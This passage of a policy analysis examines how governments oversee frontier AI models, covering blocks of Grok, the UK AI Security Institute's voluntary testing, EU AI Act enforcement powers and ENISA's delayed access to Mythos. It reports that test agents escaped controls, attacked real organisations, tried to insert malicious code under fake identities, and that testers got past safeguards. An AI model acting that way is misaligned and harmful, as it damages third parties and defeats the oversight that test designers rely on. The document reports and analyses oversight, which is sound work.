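Malaysia and the Philippines may have received assurances that X would have given anyway. X had announced its main restrictions on 14 January, before the Philippines acted, and by then it was also under pressure from Britain, the EU, India and California. Reuters tested Grok a second time after both countries had lifted their blocks, and it was still producing sexualised images for users in Britain and the United States. A small country acting alone might simply lose the service. Even Britain has this problem. Griffiths notes that Ofcom cannot seek a blocking order against a company that has already shut out British users, although the company could easily let them back in.

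The companies might also have made some of the changes without government pressure. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and xAI removed Grok's July 2025 instructions before the Turkish court ruled. Both faults embarrassed the companies and were easy to reverse. But xAI left Grok's image editing available for eight months after people noticed it in May 2025. Outside pressure probably did force the restrictions of January 2026, though it came from victims, journalists and campaigners who wanted Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, as well as from governments.

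A determined abuser can use a VPN to get around a national block in minutes, but most casual users will not bother. The craze depended on how easy it was to type a request under somebody's photo.

A larger weakness is that a block restricts users inside the country, while the person who needs protection may be in a photo that someone abroad is editing. During Malaysia's block, a user in Texas could still have asked Grok to undress a woman in Kuala Lumpur in a photo and posted the result where her friends would see it. To prevent that, Malaysia needed xAI to change what Grok would do for the user in Texas.

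## How the EU and the UK obtain American models for testing

Governments acted against Grok after its pictures had spread. To find a fault earlier, a government has to test the model, and it can test a closed American model only if the developer gives it access. British testers get access by agreement. The European Union also began by asking for access, but since 2 August 2026 it has had the legal power to demand it. Neither route requires the model to run on servers in the testers' country.

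### Britain's access by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. It has given models the same cyber tests since 2023, and Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that this lets it compare new models with earlier ones on equal terms. AISI has no legal right to obtain models, but developers cooperate, partly because the tests are useful to them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic used findings from earlier tests when it changed its defences.

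Government testers can see much more of a model than the owner of a data centre can. In September 2025 Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public cannot use, and internal security information. According to Anthropic, they could also try prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, and this deeper access helped them find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

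AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months before Mythos 5. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into systems to find hidden pieces of text. It succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The second was the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI later gave Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

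Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a factory. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the network attack could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

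The institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the institute's testers got past some of the safeguards within days but could not make the model carry out a long attack from start to finish. AISI called these results interim because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides how much time testers get.

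### An accident during British tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They found that AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' cyber filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner.

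The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of actual harm.

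Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so there were fewer than 19 independent incidents. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. But other agents misbehaved with correct instructions, and an ordinary customer would have had little chance of discovering this because customers' requests pass through Anthropic's filters. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

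### Mythos 5.1 and what AISI cannot compel

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, calls this the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had carried out a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just a week earlier.

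Anthropic did not explain its decision. Ticong reports that the company had paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident. That may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave American testers access. A general restriction to American organisations does not explain the decision either, because Mythos 5 had also been under such a restriction and AISI could still test it.

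The omission mattered because AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave and was well placed to check the improvement Anthropic reported in Mythos 5.1 before launch, when the company could still have changed the safeguards. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, and cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour.

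The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In the same article, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said that a British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is not serious, because Washington increasingly treats the American lead in AI as a security asset.

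McBride may have been too pessimistic, at least about the next release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card for Mythos 5.2, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in November, has a section on AISI's testing. So Anthropic apparently resumed cooperation within about two months. In September, though, AISI could only ask for the model. It could not delay the launch, fine Anthropic or order the company to hand the model over.

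### What the law lets the EU demand

The EU's powers come from the AI Act and depend on the developer placing a model on the EU market, which means first offering it there commercially, paid or free. The developer's headquarters can be anywhere. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

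All developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models, those that pose systemic risk, to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence.

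| Article | What the EU can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information, such as test reports and training data summaries | To check whether the developer is complying |
| 92 | Test the model itself or through independent experts, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | If the information is insufficient, or the Act's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk |
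| 93 | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer breaks its duties, refuses information or access, or ignores a required measure |

Suppose the AI Office wanted to know whether Fable 5.1 would help someone grow a pathogen. It could first ask Anthropic for the company's test results. If these were insufficient, it could demand access to the model and ask it questions directly, with the filters off if necessary. If the answers were dangerous, it could require stronger safeguards, and in an extreme case have the model taken off the European market.

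Before demanding access or measures, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which gives the developer time to argue its case. If the developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June also recorded commitments, but he had already switched the models off.

The two ceilings for fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum for big developers. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 puts those refusals under the same 3% ceiling as other breaches, so a developer cannot avoid the larger fine by refusing the office access.

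Developers have had to comply with this law since August 2025 for models released from then on. The AI Office spent the following year receiving information and holding technical discussions with them, and on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to compel them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so the law already covers Fable 5 in full but not GPT-4o.

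The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that technical discussions remain the Commission's "first tool of choice", and that the AI Office may use its formal powers where these discussions prove insufficient.

### Five months to get Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted access to Mythos to prepare Europe's defences. Anthropic had first given the model to AISI and to partners that were mainly American. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission to ask for access for ENISA. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

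OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that month. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos if necessary.

Anthropic made its offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to join Project Glasswing. But the two sides still had to agree on terms. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the EU needed to set up secure access on its own side. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems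 when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

The US order of 12 June then cut off all foreign users' access to Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered partner countries' cyber defenders, the group ENISA was about to join. After the order ended, only approved American organisations initially regained access.

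ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not receive Mythos 5.1. Such delays matter because models improve quickly. In February, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the models AISI tested in spring were ahead of that pace. At AISI's estimated rate, the cyber abilities of the leading models would have at least doubled in the five months before ENISA began testing.

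| Model | Release in 2026 | UK institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Early access | No access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested Fable 5 before launch and Mythos 5 by July | Mythos 5 from September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access before launch | No access as of September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before launch | Access within about a week |
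| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tests appear in the system card | Not known |

ENISA got Mythos 5 through a negotiated agreement that restricted how it could use the model. The Commission, not ENISA, has the power to demand a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore seems too generous in presenting ENISA's access as an early example of the Act at work. The prospect of legal powers may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but the Commission has not said whether it did. OpenAI, which was subject to the same law, needed about a week to provide access.

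Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received. If some filters were still on, ENISA's results may not match AISI's, even though both tested a model with the same name.

### From requests to possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to developers of general-purpose models under the title "Simple request for information" and were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

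In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 31 July European Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The next day, ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies.

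Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 14 October Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

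In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In four months, the AI Office has used its power to request information from these companies several times. There is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model under Article 92, required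 a measure or imposed a fine.

### Does the Act reach inside an American laboratory?

The investigations would test whether the EU can oversee what a developer does with a model inside its laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an open question for models that escape from tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

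Each side can find support in the wording of the Act.

| Argument that the Act does not apply | Reply |
|---|---|
| It excludes testing before a model reaches the market | Article 55 tells developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use |
| Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before release | Developers have to report a model of the most advanced kind to the European Commission once they know they are building it, which can be well before release |
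| Its preamble says the duties should not cover purely internal use that leaves people's rights unaffected | An agent that breaks into another organisation's systems may well affect people's rights |

The Commission could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to attack outsiders.

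If Anthropic tested Mythos 5 after releasing Fable 5, which is the same model with stricter filters, it would find it hard to invoke an exemption for work before release. The Commission would have a good case that the duties of Article 55 covered the test. If the incident came before release, the Commission could still ask whether the developer took it into account when assessing the model it later sold in Europe.

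The Commission's case is weakest for a model that a developer never offers in Europe and uses only in California, for example to write its own software. Such a model could do damage in France if it escaped, but that would not place it on the French market. The November questions avoid much of this difficulty because they concern how the companies have changed their practices, and both companies sell other models in the EU.

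### Staff, evaluators and secure facilities

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. Christoph cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, and that changes to the Act would give the office more work, such as supervising AI built into very large online platforms. Article 92 lets the office appoint outside experts, but it would have to compete with developers for them.

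A staff shortage affects the first power as well as the second. In an open letter, Pour Demain, two other organisations and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the AI Office can require a company to answer and fine it for a false answer, but may not notice that the answer is false.

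The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. It wanted the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive cyber abilities itself, and complained that ENISA had spent weeks asking a private American company for a place in its programme. CEPS described Europe as "queuing" for access and said the Fable 5 shutdown had shown that Washington could prevent Europe from getting access at all.

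The Commission has started to build this capacity. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, and its July action plan aims to improve evaluation and set up regular arrangements for secure access. Techzine reports that a secure testing platform, developed with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is due by the end of 2026.

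AISI's July accident shows why such a platform is worth waiting for. The institute has years of experience and still failed to watch its agents closely enough. If the AI Office forced a developer to hand over an unfiltered model and then lost control of the model, the next developer would have a strong argument for giving the office less access.

### If a developer keeps a model out of Europe

The EU's powers apply only to models offered on its market, so a developer could avoid them by not offering a model there. Withholding Fable 5.1 would be expensive because it has many European customers. Withholding a specialised model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to selected American organisations, would cost much less.

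Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe. The Commission's AI Office could therefore argue that Article 92 entitles it to test that model without the filters, which would tell it much of what it wanted to know about Mythos 5.1. Nobody has tested this argument, and it would fail against a developer that released no version of its model in Europe. Keeping a model out of Europe is also becoming less attractive for Anthropic, which now lets organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

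The US government can also affect the order in which others get access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview of certain models for the government before any other "trusted partner" sees them. A European demand for the same model could therefore put a developer under conflicting pressure from Europe and the US government, which can stop exports. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, so the Commission has to consider the political consequences of a large fine as well as the legal case for it.

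Even if an order to withdraw a model from the market succeeded, an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon. Malaysia's block on Grok had the same weakness. For that risk, the power to make the developer fix the model is more useful than the power to remove it.

### Would servers in the EU have helped?

A model in Virginia is on the EU market if it answers the lawyer in Paris. Running a model in Stockholm only for American customers does not put it on that market, so its location alone would not bring it under these powers. The server's location also does not matter for information requests, because the developer has the test results and training records.

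Evaluators usually need an interface to the model and someone at the developer who can turn off its filters, and both can be in San Francisco. If Anthropic refused to cooperate, AWS's engineers in Stockholm could show officials the machines, but Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act do not provide for searching a data centre. Local servers would make it somewhat easier to confirm that a withdrawn model had stopped running on them. They would do little to help officials collect a fine from Anthropic, because AWS owns them.

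Negotiations and the US order caused ENISA's long wait. Fable 5 was already available from Stockholm in June, but this did not give ENISA access to Mythos any sooner.

The location that could make a difference is the testers' own facility, if the developer delivers the weights there. If ENISA had started testing on 1 June through Anthropic's online service, the US order would have ended its work eleven days later. If ENISA had also had a usable copy of the model on the EU's planned platform, its staff could physically have continued. But it is unclear whether Article 92 obliges a developer to deliver its weights if access through an interface would be enough. And if the US reimposed its controls, Anthropic would need a US licence to send them.
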